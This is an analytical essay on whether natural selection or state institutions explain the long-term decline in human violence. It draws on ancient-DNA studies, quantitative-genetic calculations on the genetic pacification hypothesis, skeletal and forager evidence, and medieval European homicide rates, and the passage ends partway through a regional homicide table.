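Alleles can become more common without being useful. Migrants bring their own alleles, and in small populations some alleles spread by chance, a process called genetic drift. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) separated these effects from selection using DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and nearby parts of the Near East over a span of 18,000 years. The geneticist David Reich led the work, which added genetic data from 10,016 people to the published record.

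For each of 9.7 million variants, the researchers first estimated how common an allele should have been in a person's population, given that person's genetic similarity to everyone else in the sample. They then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the estimate. If an allele kept becoming more common over the centuries, by more than changes in ancestry could explain, they inferred that selection had favoured it. The combination of alleles that predicts height today showed an overwhelming trend over time, but the trend disappeared when the researchers corrected for ancestry.

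They identified 479 places in the genome that were more than 99 per cent likely to have been under selection, and project that the true number exceeds 3,800. Earlier studies of ancient DNA had found about 21 at most. Selection on immune and metabolic traits intensified in the Bronze Age, plausibly because of new diets, larger populations and life among farm animals. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks regards the result as confirming a model of accelerating evolution that he and his colleagues proposed almost twenty years earlier.

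Human genes have therefore changed since the Stone Age, at least in this region. But selection accounted for only about 2 per cent of all the changes in allele frequency, and it worked slowly. A selected allele typically had an advantage of 0.86 per cent. In the model that Akbari and colleagues used, an allele with that advantage and a starting frequency of 10 per cent would reach only 10.4 per cent in ten generations and about 33 per cent in 10,000 years.

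The researchers looked for effects on behaviour in two ways, first by checking which traits the strongly selected variants influence today. These variants accounted for 5.7 times their expected share of the heritability of blood, immune and inflammatory traits. The figure was 1.2 times for behavioural traits and 1.0 for psychiatric and neurological traits, neither clearly different from chance. But this method would miss weak selection spread across many variants, and selection on most behaviour would probably take that form.

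The second method used polygenic scores, which add up the many alleles a person carries that are associated with a trait today, usually giving more weight to those with larger effects. The researchers calculated scores from 563 association studies and tested whether the scores had changed over time. Among the 12 examples they highlight, scores for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, smoking and body fat fell, while scores for intelligence test performance, household income and years of schooling rose. The last three rose by 0.6 to 1.1 standard deviations over 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. The 12 examples do not include empathy, trust, aggression or crime, and the article discusses no results for any of these. Its findings are therefore not evidence either way on whether prosocial dispositions changed.

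### Why today's scores do not reveal ancient temperaments

Alleles linked to a behaviour today may have been selected because of a different effect, so the behavioural scores are not a reliable record of ancient character. Europeans, for example, had no tobacco until the sixteenth century, so earlier selection on the alleles in the smoking score must have acted on some other effect. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* makes the same point about income and schooling, and warns that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier.

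Many alleles also affect several traits at once. The alleles associated with more schooling today overlap considerably with those associated with a lower risk of diabetes, so selection on metabolism could have changed the schooling score, or the reverse. Similar overlaps make it unsafe to infer a change in empathy from a change in another trait. Warrier and colleagues found that alleles for higher self-reported empathy are slightly more likely to be alleles for a higher risk of schizophrenia. The fall in the schizophrenia score doesn't establish that farmers became less empathetic, because the correlation is weak, at about 0.2, and most of the alleles that influence one trait could have changed without moving the average of the other.

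A direct test of stability would need a good polygenic score for empathy, which researchers cannot build from an association study that found no significant variants. If they applied a weak score to ancient DNA and found no trend, they could not tell whether the dispositions had been stable or the score was too poor to detect a change. The alleles may also have had different effects in the past. A variant that raises 23andMe customers' scores on an empathy questionnaire may have had no influence on how Neolithic farmers treated their neighbours.

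For schooling, Akbari and colleagues were able to rule out hidden ancestry differences as the cause of the trend. They repeated the test with genetic effects measured in East Asians, whose population structure is unrelated to that of ancient Europe, and with effects measured within families. The trend remained in both tests, though it was weaker with the within-family effects. Similar checks on empathy or aggression will require much larger association studies, and would apply only to West Eurasia until researchers have comparable collections of ancient DNA from elsewhere.

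### Whether executions made Europeans gentler

The most specific claim that recent selection changed a prosocial disposition concerns restraint from violence. The anthropologists Peter Frost and Henry Harpending made it in their 2015 paper *Western Europe, State Formation, and Genetic Pacification*. English courts executed many men between 1500 and 1750, and homicide fell about tenfold over the same period, by the estimates they used. Frost and Harpending argued that the executions removed violent men's genes from the population and could explain a little over half of the fall.

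Their argument relies on the breeder's equation, which farmers and biologists use to predict the effect of selective breeding:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between a trait's average among those who become parents and its average across their whole generation. The response, R, is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next. Only the heritable part of the parents' difference passes to their children, so R equals S multiplied by heritability.

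Weight and Harpending illustrate how selective departure can change a heritable trait with the Old Order Amish, a Christian community in North America that marries within itself and loses about a tenth of its young people in each generation. If the tenth least suited to Amish life leave, those who stay average 0.2 standard deviations above the original mean in suitability. With a heritability of 0.5, the next generation will average 0.1 standard deviations above that original mean, which adds up to 1 standard deviation in ten generations. On a personality test, 25 young Amish men differed from 25 of their neighbours by more than 2 standard deviations. Weight and Harpending concluded that family transmission and other social forces must explain most of the difference.

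The same steps apply to executions. Suppose men's propensity to violence follows a bell curve, and the state executes the most violent 1.5 per cent of men in each generation before they have children. The remaining men average 0.038 standard deviations less violent than all men did. If the state executes no women, the average for both parents together falls by half as much, so S is 0.019. With a heritability of 0.5, R is about 0.01 standard deviations per generation, or 0.1 over the ten generations from 1500 to 1750.

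Researchers estimate how large a shift the fall in homicide requires with a threshold model, in which people kill if their propensity to do so exceeds a fixed level. At 30 homicides per 100,000 people a year, and one victim for each killer, that level is 3.43 standard deviations above the average. At 3 per 100,000, it is 4.01 above. The average would therefore have had to fall by about 0.6 standard deviations, six times the 0.1 that the executions could have produced. A shift of 0.1 would have reduced the rate from 30 to about 21. This calculation counts only the people who kill in a single year. Counting everyone who kills at any time in forty years of adult life raises the required shift to nearly 0.8.

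Frost and Harpending use the same equation and get a much higher share. Marginal Revolution's *Politically Incorrect Paper of the Day* quotes their calculation, in which courts, prisons and killings at the scene of the crime removed 1 to 2 per cent of men in each generation. The resulting selection differential is 0.027 to 0.049, compared with the 0.08 they thought necessary. The table compares their upper estimate with the calculation above.

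| Assumption | Frost and Harpending, upper estimate | Women unselected, heritability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Men removed in each generation | 2% | 1.5% |
| Selection differential among men | 0.049 | 0.038 |
| Selection differential for both parents | 0.049 | 0.019 |
| Selection differential needed | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Share of the fall explained | about 60% | about 17% |

The result depends most on how the calculation treats women. The quoted passage compares the figure for men directly with the required 0.08, as if mothers had undergone the same selection as fathers. Selection may have acted on women indirectly, if violent men married women with similar dispositions and their widows had no more children. The true figure would then lie between half the male value and the full male value.

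The required selection differential also depends on heritability and the number of generations. A tenfold fall in ten generations needs about 0.12 if heritability is 0.5, and 0.08 would be enough only if heritability were about 0.7. In the lecture *Quantitative Genetics*, Harpending also gets 0.08, but for a hundredfold fall over 32 generations with a heritability of 0.5. He treats the rates as per 10,000 people instead of per 100,000, though correcting this lowers the answer only to 0.07. His calculation spreads the change over 800 years, so its result shouldn't be compared with the effect of executions concentrated in 250 of those years.

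The figure of 1.5 per cent comes from an earlier calculation by Harpending. *Genetic pacification in medieval Europe* (2012), a post on Frost's blog Evo and Proud, quotes him as writing that a differential of 0.07 would arise if the most homicidal 1.5 per cent failed to reproduce. On a bell curve, however, removing 1.5 per cent yields a differential of 0.038, and a differential of 0.07 requires removing about 3 per cent.

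### Who was hanged, and when

Both columns of the table assume that the state killed exactly the most violent men, and did so before they had children. Frost has since conceded that neither assumption is quite true. In Evo and Proud (2024), he writes that many violent men would have had children before they were caught, and that courts did not execute men for violence alone. He cites the historian Barbara Hanawalt's finding that jurors in fourteenth-century England acquitted murderers more readily than thieves because they saw a fatal fight as an understandable way to settle a quarrel. Courts mostly hanged the poor and strangers without friends. In early Renaissance Venice, nobles made up 4 per cent of the population and committed nearly a quarter of the recorded assaults, and Frost notes that elsewhere prominent men were seldom hanged.

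Prison deaths are also a poor measure of selection against violence. In one medieval English jail, a quarter of the inmates died before trial and only a quarter were convicted, so disease may well have killed many people who had done nothing violent.

Frost replies that medieval courts were trying to identify criminal types, and that a man who would steal a horse was probably also willing to kill. This may be partly right, since theft and violence tend to occur in the same people today. But if the connection is only partial, selection would be much weaker. The most violent 1.5 per cent of men would average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the men who died averaged only 1 standard deviation above it, the selection differential among men falls from 0.038 to 0.015. If they had also had half the usual number of children before dying, it falls to less than 0.008. The average would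 then shift by about 0.02 standard deviations over ten generations, which would reduce a homicide rate of 30 to about 28.

Other assumptions could raise the estimate. Frost points out that robbers often killed witnesses as well as victims, so one execution might have prevented several murders. That would lower the homicide rate directly, but it would not change later generations' propensity for violence beyond the effect already counted. He also argues that violent men who escaped execution had trouble finding wives and work, and sank into classes that left fewer surviving children. If so, selection could have been stronger than the executions alone imply. Measuring it would require records linking men's violence to the number of their surviving children. A general difference in fertility between rich and poor would not establish that link, particularly where the rich were more violent.

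Weight and Harpending also defend the plausibility of genetic change by comparing it with height. They calculate that a fall from 40 homicides per 100,000 to 1 over 600 years requires a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations, and remark that European heights have changed at a comparable rate. They do not claim that genes explain most of the decline. The comparison also works against a genetic reading, because better nutrition and health produced much of the change in height. The environment can therefore move the average of a highly heritable trait that far.

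Another weakness of the threshold model is that homicide rates alone cannot distinguish a lower average propensity from a higher threshold. A higher threshold means that it takes more to make the same person kill. Courts that settle disputes, or neighbours who no longer admire fighters, could raise it by 0.6 standard deviations without changing anyone's genes.

Frost has proposed a test using DNA from skeletons buried between the eleventh century and the early twentieth. He would track alleles of a few genes, such as MAOA and DRD4, that earlier studies had linked to male aggression. But when Vassos and colleagues (2014) pooled the studies of such genes, they found no variant reliably associated with violence. A polygenic score would be a better measure, but the expected shift is small and the time is short. Akbari and colleagues put the typical error in dating ancient remains at 10 to 20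 generations, which is at least as long as the entire period of frequent executions, though documents can date some medieval graves more precisely.

Ancient DNA gives a rough idea of the speed of genetic change. Akbari and colleagues found one of the strongest trends in the genetic score for skin colour, which moved by 1.8 standard deviations in 10,000 years, or about 0.005 standard deviations a generation. Explaining the fall in homicide by genetics alone would require a change of about 0.06 a generation. The two rates are not quite comparable, because a score captures only part of the genetic influence on a trait, and selection can be unusually strong for a short time. Executions may have contributed slightly to the decline, but most of it needs another explanation.

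### Self-domestication

Executions may have had a greater effect much earlier. Darwin suggested in 1871 that societies slowly eliminate some of their worst dispositions by executing or imprisoning criminals. The primatologist Richard Wrangham applied a similar idea to foragers. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* summarises his argument that men in early human groups banded together to kill bullies who tried to dominate them. In this account, the killings selected against aggression over many generations and gave humans some of the features that distinguish domestic animals from wild ones. Dogs have milder tempers than wolves, as well as smaller faces and teeth, and modern human skulls differ from those of earlier humans in similar ways.

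Wrangham distinguishes reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned. His hypothesis concerns reactive aggression. Because ambushing and killing a bully takes planning, the process would have favoured people who kept their tempers and could plot together. This could explain why humans fight far less often than chimpanzees in daily life but still organise wars.

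Supporters cite a Siberian experiment that began in 1959 as evidence that selection can produce such changes together. Dmitri Belyaev bred foxes from the tamest animals in each generation, and within a few decades he had foxes that sought human company, some with floppy ears or patches of white fur. Lord and colleagues (2019) later showed that the foxes came from Canadian fur farms where some of these features already existed, which weakens the claim that tameness brought them about. Selection did change the foxes' temperament, but Belyaev allowed only a small fraction of the animals to breed, which is far more severe selection than any human group is likely to have imposed.

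Wrangham dates the start of self-domestication to at least 300,000 years ago, or about 11,000 generations. Cieri and colleagues (2014) found that brow ridges and faces shrank mainly after 80,000 years ago, or about 3,000 generations. Over that much time, even weak selection could have had a large effect. If 0.1 per cent of men had died in each generation because of their tempers, and the other assumptions of the execution model held, the average temper would have moved by more than 2 standard deviations in 3,000 generations. This calculation cannot show that such a change happened, and Wrangham says that nobody can measure how often early humans executed one another. On either date, the change was well advanced before anyone farmed. The first villagers would already have been comparatively even-tempered, so self-domestication cannot account for a rise or fall in violence after that.

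## Violence before and during the first states, from bones and ethnographies

To estimate how often people killed one another before writing existed, researchers rely on wounds in ancient skeletons and on ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of societies they have lived among. Geneticists cannot learn this from DNA. Both sources have large gaps, and much of the dispute over early violence is about how to fill them.

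### Reading violence from bones

A fracture that has begun to heal shows that the victim survived the blow. An unhealed one may have been fatal, but archaeologists must first rule out damage that happened in the ground. Fresh bone tends to break at an oblique angle. Bone that has lost its collagen, the protein that makes it flexible, tends to break at right angles to its surface, and the break often differs in colour from the surrounding bone. Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023), in *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, used these signs to exclude damage after death. They also counted a skull wound only if it was above the line where a hat brim would sit, because blows tend to land there, while accidents usually injure the head lower down.

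Such rules cannot exclude every accidental injury. *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so* cites an estimate that about 18 per cent of people in the modern United States have had a brain injury, mostly without any violence. That is close to the share of injured skulls in many ancient cemeteries. Violent deaths can also be undercounted, because a knife in the stomach, poison or an infected cut can kill without marking the skeleton. Nobody knows what fraction of killings marked the bone in any ancient population, but if it was half, a cemetery where 2 per cent of skeletons have fatal wounds would represent a community where 4 per cent of people died violently.

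Motives are even harder to determine. *War Before History* (2008) points out that a single embedded arrowhead could come from a murder, an execution or a hunting accident. A cemetery with many embedded points, unhealed fractures on the left front of the skull, broken forearms and missing body parts leaves no doubt about war.

Cemeteries are also a biased sample of the dead. A society that admires warriors may give them richer graves, which archaeologists find more easily, while soldiers who die on a distant campaign may never be buried at home. A single massacre can add dozens of victims to a sample. SciTechDaily's *Prehistoric victory celebrations were far more brutal than we thought* describes Neolithic mass graves in France that researchers interpret as the remains of victory celebrations in which people were ritually executed and trophies were taken from bodies.

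Violence is older than farming. At Sima de los Huesos in Spain, nine skulls about 430,000 years old have wounds from around the time of death. According to *Bioengineering approaches to dynamic impact analysis for cranial fracture interpretation in archaeology*, one of the nine took two blows to the forehead from the same object. Archaeology Magazine's *Jaw Wound in 90,000-Year-Old Fossil Points to Violence Among Modern Humans* (2026) reports a much later victim who seems to have been buried, since the bones had no marks from carnivores or weather. The researchers regard this find as evidence about care of the injured as well as violence.

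A few cases are not enough to estimate a rate of violence. Thomson and Halstead's *Violence Before Agriculture* covers 13,732 skeletons of foragers from before farming, but only 154 of them are more than 14,000 years old. The earliest clear evidence of war, the cemetery of Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, dates from about 14,000 years ago. The site accounts for almost all of the paper's relatively high estimate of violence in the Palaeolithic, the period before the last ice age ended.

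Scholars have nevertheless drawn firm conclusions about earlier war. *Pinker's List* (2013) argues that war could have shaped human psychology through selection only if it was present throughout human evolution, and that archaeology shows it was not. *The Origins of Warfare and Violence* (2020), a chapter in a history edited by Fagan, Fibiger and colleagues, calls warfare in the deep past "pervasive and deadly". Neither position is secure with only 154 skeletons spread over most of the species' existence. Archaeologists have found no earlier site like Jebel Sahaba, but this is weak evidence of peace because they have found so few earlier burials of any kind.

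### Recent foragers as stand-ins for ancient ones

Ethnographers can ask how people died, so they can learn of killings that left no mark on bone. But they seldom witness killings, and they depend on informants who may forget, boast or protect a relative. Their samples are also tiny. In a group of 1,000 people, one killing in fifteen years gives a rate of 6.7 per 100,000 a year, and a second killing would double it.

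Contact with states can also distort the rates by exposing foragers to dangers that ancient foragers did not face. A list of forager societies by the economist Samuel Bowles attributes 30 per cent of deaths among the Ache of Paraguay to war. *The prehistoric psychopath*, Thomson and Halstead's article in Works in Progress presenting their findings to general readers, points out that loggers with guns inflicted most of the violent deaths in Bowles's source.

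To limit this problem, Thomson and Halstead used a list by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who started from 339 forager societies and removed those that rode horses, lived in settled hierarchies, trapped for the fur trade or relied on farmers for grain. Fewer than half remained, and from these he chose 49 that anthropologists had described well, preferably soon after first contact. Only a few of the 49 have usable figures for killings, and the median rate among those few is 124 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year.

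The list is also biased. Almost half of its societies live in the Arctic, which people reached only in the last 30,000 years. It also omits foragers who settled where food was plentiful. The anthropologist Paul Roscoe thinks these foragers may resemble ancient people better than those who survived in deserts and forests do. Before farmers took the best land, foragers could live there more densely, with more rivals close by. In New Guinea, Roscoe identified ten such societies living on sago palms and other wild foods in wetlands. Their average population density was more than six times that of typical nomads, and they appear to have been considerably more violent.

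Thomson and Halstead reply that settled foragers should have left more remains than nomads did, yet archaeologists have found little sign of them from before about 50,000 years ago, and after that mainly in Europe. This is a reasonable answer for inland areas, but on coasts, where food was richest, the rising sea has covered many of the places where settled foragers would have lived. If Roscoe is right, the figure of 124 is too low.

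### From 14 per cent of deaths to 100 per 100,000

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker estimated that at least 14 per cent of prehistoric hunter-gatherers died violently. To compare this share with modern rates, researchers multiply it by the overall death rate:

violent deaths per 100,000 a year = violent share of deaths × all deaths per 100,000 a year

Thomson and Halstead assume 3,001 deaths from all causes per 100,000 foragers a year, the middle figure from five recent societies. Pinker's 14 per cent then becomes about 420 deaths per 100,000 a year (0.14 × 3,001). The conversion matters because the share also depends on how often people die of other causes. If a tenth of all deaths are violent in a population of constant size, about 333 in every 100,000 people die violently each year when the average lifespan is 30 years, but only 100 when it is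 100 years.

Thomson and Halstead's own estimate from skeletons is 103, about a quarter of 420. They used around 150 sites, compared with 21 in Pinker's source, and left out the farming villages that Pinker included. They then raised the count to allow for killings that left no mark and for decayed bones, an adjustment they admit involved much guesswork.

The skeletons Thomson and Halstead used came mainly from a dataset by José María Gómez and colleagues (2016). Gómez's team had collected causes of death for more than a thousand mammal species and placed them on the mammal family tree, where close relatives tend to have similar rates of killing their own kind. They predicted from the position of *Homo sapiens* among the primates that other humans would cause about 2 per cent of human deaths, which is high for a mammal. Thomson and Halstead's figure of 103 per 100,000 is higher still, equivalent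 to about 3.4 per cent of deaths, though part of the difference may come from their allowance for invisible wounds.

The 2 per cent is a statistical expectation, not evidence of a gene for killing. Related species also share ways of life, such as living in groups or defending territory, which could lead to similar rates of killing even if their temperaments differ.

### The table that both sides accept

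Pinker (2022), in *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, praised the reanalysis and adopted its figures.

| Population | Evidence | Violent deaths per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Recent foragers | Ethnographies | 124 |
| Foragers before farming | Skeletons | 103 |
| Recent subsistence farmers | Ethnographies | 595 |
| Early farmers without states | Skeletons | 277 |
| World, twentieth century | Modern records | 75 |
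| World, early twenty-first century | Modern records | 8 |

Pinker focuses mainly on the difference between societies with and without states. All four stateless rates are higher than both modern ones, which fits the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's 1651 argument that people need a powerful government to keep the peace. Thomson and Halstead focus more on the difference between foragers and farmers. On their reading, violence rose after farming began, by a factor of 2.7 in the skeletons and nearly five in the ethnographies. Both patterns are in the same table, so each side can accept the table without giving up its main point.

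Pinker had to give up his high estimate of violent death among foragers, which matters for the study of human nature. If 14 per cent of people died violently for most of human history, selection would have strongly favoured skill in killing and in escaping killers. At 3 or 4 per cent, that pressure would have been weaker but still considerable, since people who die young lose most of their chance to have children.

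The margin between foragers and the twentieth century is also narrow. Thomson and Halstead note that modern victims had better medical care. If doctors saved a third of the people who would otherwise have died from violence, the twentieth-century rate of 75 would have been about 112 without them, which is between the two forager figures. Pinker considers this speculative. Modern weapons also complicate the comparison, because a machine gun or a bomb can turn the same hostility into more deaths. Neither correction would bring the present century's rate of 8 near 103, but two decades are a short sample, and a single large war could change the figure.

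The figure of 277 for early farmers is less certain than the figures next to it, because Thomson and Halstead had to assume that farmers died at the same overall rate as foragers. More fundamentally, the table includes no ancient state. It compares stateless people with the modern world, which has hospitals, schools and plentiful food as well as states, so it cannot show what happened when the first states appeared.

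### Whether foragers fought rarely but lethally

Thomson and Halstead explain the forager rate by how easily humans can kill. People have thin skin and weak muscles, but they can use spears and poison and plan ambushes. Chimpanzees are over 150 times more likely than humans to start a violent attack, but most of their attacks kill nobody. Thomson and Halstead conclude that humans have a natural aversion to violence, and that it usually kept the peace among foragers, who had no police or courts.

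Violence was plausibly rare in daily life. At 100 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year, a camp of 50 would lose one member to violence every twenty years on average. In Popular Science's *Why societies experience cycles of violence and peace*, the archaeologist Linda Fibiger thinks most prehistoric people would have been aware of violence or known somebody who encountered it. Violence could have been both rare and widely known, because one killing in a generation would have affected everyone in a small community.

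Most fights were not fatal, since skulls with healed wounds outnumber those with fatal ones. *Broken Skulls and the State!* reports that the review by Eisner and Peng (2026) found injuries on roughly 10 to 25 per cent of adult skulls in Europe, the Andes, the Levant, north China and Mesoamerica. Wounds from around the time of death appear on only 1 to 3 per cent of skeletons in ordinary burial grounds. Even allowing for some accidents and for fatal stabbings that left no trace, people survived several head injuries for each one that killed them. Human fights may still be deadlier than those of chimpanzees. Many of these skulls belonged to farmers, so this evidence is weaker for nomads.

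The evidence for an aversion to violence is weaker, because other things also restrained foragers. They valued peacemakers, settled some quarrels by ritual duels and could move camp when tempers rose. They also feared revenge, which motivated 70 per cent of killings in a study of Amazonian societies and 61 per cent of more than 1,000 military actions in Roscoe's records from New Guinea. Someone who holds back because he fears retaliation from the victim's brothers may feel no reluctance to kill.

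The two motives predict different behaviour where an attacker has little to fear. Wrangham's theory of male coalitions predicts that men will attack when they heavily outnumber their victims. Thomson and Halstead respond that relatives' revenge made such attacks dangerous, and cite Fry and Söderberg's finding that competition for resources or women explained only 8 per cent of killings between groups. That finding is evidence against frequent wars of conquest, but it does not establish an inner aversion if fear of revenge stopped them.

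Rates of violent death also vary too much among forager societies for a shared aversion to killing to explain why some were peaceful. The Murngin of Australia had a rate of 330 per 100,000, fifty times the Hadza's 6.6. The Jomon foragers of Japan, whose skeletons span 9,000 years, had a rate of about 30. All three may have had an evolved reluctance to kill, but customs, neighbours or local conditions must have determined how much it affected their behaviour.

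The restraints did not work especially well either. Thomson and Halstead's average homicide rate for foragers is about twice that of Jamaica, which they give as the country with the world's highest rate, at 52 per 100,000 a year. They suggest that unusually antisocial men committed many of the killings, taking advantage of neighbours who were reluctant to fight. One of their examples is an Inuit man who wanted a seal hunter's wife. He approached the hunter as a friend, and then he and his brother-in-law murdered him. Such men surely existed, but if revenge motivated most killings, as it did in the Amazon and New Guinea, many killers were probably ordinary people with a grievance.

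### The Middle East from the first villages to the empires

Baten and colleagues gathered 3,539 adult and adolescent skeletons from Turkey, Iraq, Iran, Syria, Lebanon, Israel and Jordan. They measured violence by the share of skeletons with weapon wounds or injuries to the upper skull, fatal or not. Over the whole period the share was 9.1 per cent.

| Period | Years BCE | Skeletons | Level of violence |
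|---|---|---|---|
| Neolithic and earlier | 12,000–4500 | 1,186 | Low |
| Chalcolithic (Copper Age) | 4500–3300 | 581 | Highest |
| Early Bronze Age | 3300–2000 | 1,175 | Below the peak |
| Middle Bronze Age | 2000–1550 | 199 | Low |
| Late Bronze Age | 1550–1200 | 65 | Probably rising |
| Iron Age | 1200–400 | 333 | Above the Middle Bronze Age, below the peak |

Farming villages existed in the region for thousands of years before violence peaked, so farming alone did not cause the surge. Violence rose as towns grew, the climate became drier and the first elites competed for land and labour. These elites led what Baten and colleagues call proto-states, which could do little to settle quarrels among their subjects.

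Violence fell as states became more capable. From about 2500 BCE, Mesopotamian rulers built centralised kingdoms and later empires. Written law codes and courts expanded most between 2400 and 1700 BCE, and long-distance trade flourished. Inequality kept rising, so it is a poor explanation for the decline in violence. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for region, battle sites, royal burials, droughts, iron weapons, horses and population size.

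The fall in violence is clear in the Levant, but in Turkey, which supplied two-thirds of the skeletons, the change from the Chalcolithic to the Early Bronze Age could be due to chance. Mesopotamia had the strongest early states and the lowest share of injuries overall, at 6.3 per cent, but only 12 of its skeletons date from the Chalcolithic, too few to measure how much violence fell there.

The later rise is less certain. Only 65 skeletons represent the Late Bronze Age, when drought and invasion brought down many of the region's cities. The Iron Age sample is larger, but once the analysis adjusts for battle sites and royal burials, violence in that period is no higher than in the Early Bronze Age. It exceeds only the very low estimate for the Middle Bronze Age, which is based on 199 skeletons.

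Fewer broken skulls at home also don't necessarily mean that states killed fewer people. Baten and colleagues think Bronze Age rulers redirected some violence towards foreign enemies, and injuries cluster near the eastern borders where Mesopotamian kings recorded their campaigns. Professional soldiers did more of the fighting, which would have spared farmers and traders. A man who died abroad in the king's army would be missing from his village's cemetery, so the cemetery would understate the violence the villagers suffered.

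### Other regions

Early farmers in Europe seem to have experienced more violence than the first Middle Eastern villagers. Eisner and Peng estimate that 11 per cent of Neolithic European skeletons have violent head injuries, and the mass graves in France confirm that some communities fought wars. The first Middle Eastern farmers may have fought less because they had more room to avoid one another, but nine-tenths of the skeletons from that period come from Turkey and may not represent the whole region.

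Shares of injured skeletons from different studies are hard to compare directly. Eisner and Peng report head injuries on more than 25 per cent of skeletons from the southern Levant, while Baten and colleagues report a share of 10.8 per cent for a wider area of the Levant. The two studies covered different periods and places and counted injuries differently. Such differences are one reason Martin and Harrod, in *Bioarchaeological Contributions to the Study of Violence*, warn against "easy quantification". Changes over time within one study are more informative because the same counting rules apply throughout.

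Lab Manager's *Study Reveals a Long History of Violence in Ancient Hunter-Gatherer Societies* describes a study of 10,000 years of burials in northern Chile, which found violence throughout. The people buried there foraged and fished in and around the Atacama Desert. They had no state, so their injuries are evidence against the view that violence began with states. The injuries also give reason not to treat the peaceful Hadza as typical.

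Violence among Andean farmers rose and fell several times. Injuries became more common after 400 BCE, when communities began building fortified settlements on hilltops, and violence was worst between 1000 and 1450 CE. In the Nazca highlands, according to *Leveraging Multi‐Isotope Systems to Investigate Conflict, Food Insecurity, and Elevated Nitrogen Isotope*, the average number of injuries per skull rose from 0.10 to 0.80. About 38 per cent of people had skull fractures, and 13 per cent had wounds from around the time of death, many times the usual share. Women, children and old people often had wounds at the back of the head, probably because attackers struck them as they fled. The killers apparently cared only that their victims belonged to the other side, an extreme form of parochialism.

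Violence seems to have declined after the Inca conquered the highlands in the mid-fifteenth century. Their rule lasted less than a hundred years, too short for genetic change to explain the decline.

### States as a cause

Eisner and Peng found no steady decline in violence from prehistory to the present. In several regions, violence fell when states consolidated and rose when they broke down. Some of the highest levels of injury come from civil wars and collapsing empires, so having a state did not guarantee peace. Nor was a state necessary for peace, since the lowest levels in the southern Andes come from settled communities without one.

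The rises and falls in violence count against a purely genetic explanation, since selection would have had to reverse direction each time. They fit the view that institutions influence how often people act on dispositions they already have. But Baten and colleagues say they cannot draw causal conclusions, because states, courts and trade grew together in the Bronze Age. Merchants who needed peaceful roads may have reduced violence as much as judges did. Peace may also have come first, since a ruler can tax and administer a peaceful region more easily than a violent one.

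Researchers also need to measure the strength of a state separately from the violence it is supposed to reduce. If they judge a state's strength by how many skulls are broken, the theory cannot be proven wrong. Baten and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using law codes, building programmes and trade goods as evidence of state strength, but each of their periods lasts for centuries, so a law code and a fall in violence within the same period could be several generations apart.

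Climate is the main rival explanation. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years* examined 7,983 adults from 116 sites or clusters of sites in the central Andes and found that both conditions were good predictors of peace. Baten and colleagues detected no significant effect of drought in the Middle East, though their measure recorded only long dry and cold spells and could have missed a run of bad harvests in one valley. A stable climate could reduce violence directly, by sparing people from hunger, and also help rulers collect taxes and run courts. Separating these effects would require dated cemeteries from neighbouring valleys that had the same weather but came under a state at different times.

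## Homicide and war in written records since the Middle Ages

From the thirteenth century onwards, English clerks recorded who had killed whom, when, and often over what quarrel. Historians can use these records to follow killing from one decade to the next, whereas archaeologists often cannot date a broken skull to within a century. They can therefore compare changes in killing with the growth of courts, churches, schools and trade.

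### From a court roll to a homicide rate

When someone in medieval England died suddenly, the local bailiff assembled a jury for the coroner, who investigated such deaths. The jurors heard witnesses and named a suspect, and a scribe summarised their findings. Researchers quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Medieval Murder Maps* think many inquests were a "best guess" about what happened. But naming the wrong suspect doesn't distort a homicide rate, because the rate depends only on the number of killings and the size of the population.

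Royal judges visiting London in 1278 recorded 145 homicides in the 25 years since their last visit (Eisner 2003, *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*). That is about six a year, or roughly 15 per 100,000 people if the city had 40,000 inhabitants and half that if it had 80,000. Eisner collected some 390 estimates of homicide rates in western Europe, and argues that even large errors in the population figures could not produce a fall of between tenfold and fiftyfold.

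Court records also list only the suspects who came to trial. In Amsterdam, a comparison with reports on inspected bodies suggests that as few as a tenth of killings led to a trial. Later courts caught a larger share of killers, so trial records should make the fall in violence look smaller than it was. A change of source can also make violence appear to fall. Estimates for German and Swiss towns drop sharply after 1400, when the main source changes from lists of banished suspects, many of whom had fled before any trial, to trial records.

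Better medicine also makes the decline in violence look larger than it was, because more victims now survive. The historian Eric Monkkonen estimated the effect from how long victims took to die. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about a quarter died at once and another quarter within a day, and modern doctors could have saved most of the rest. If they could also have saved half of all victims in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, the average European homicide rate for that period would fall from 32 per 100,000 to 16, still more than ten times the twentieth-century average of 1.4. Medicine also did little for the wounded until the late nineteenth century, and most of the decline had happened by then.

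### The decline by region

Eisner's estimates average 41 homicides per 100,000 people a year for the fifteenth century, 19 for the sixteenth, 11 for the seventeenth and 3.2 for the eighteenth. The table gives his regional averages for selected periods, and an asterisk marks those based on fewer than five estimates.

| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
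|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | 56* |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1650–1699 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 3* | – |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 8* | 9 |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2 | 12 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

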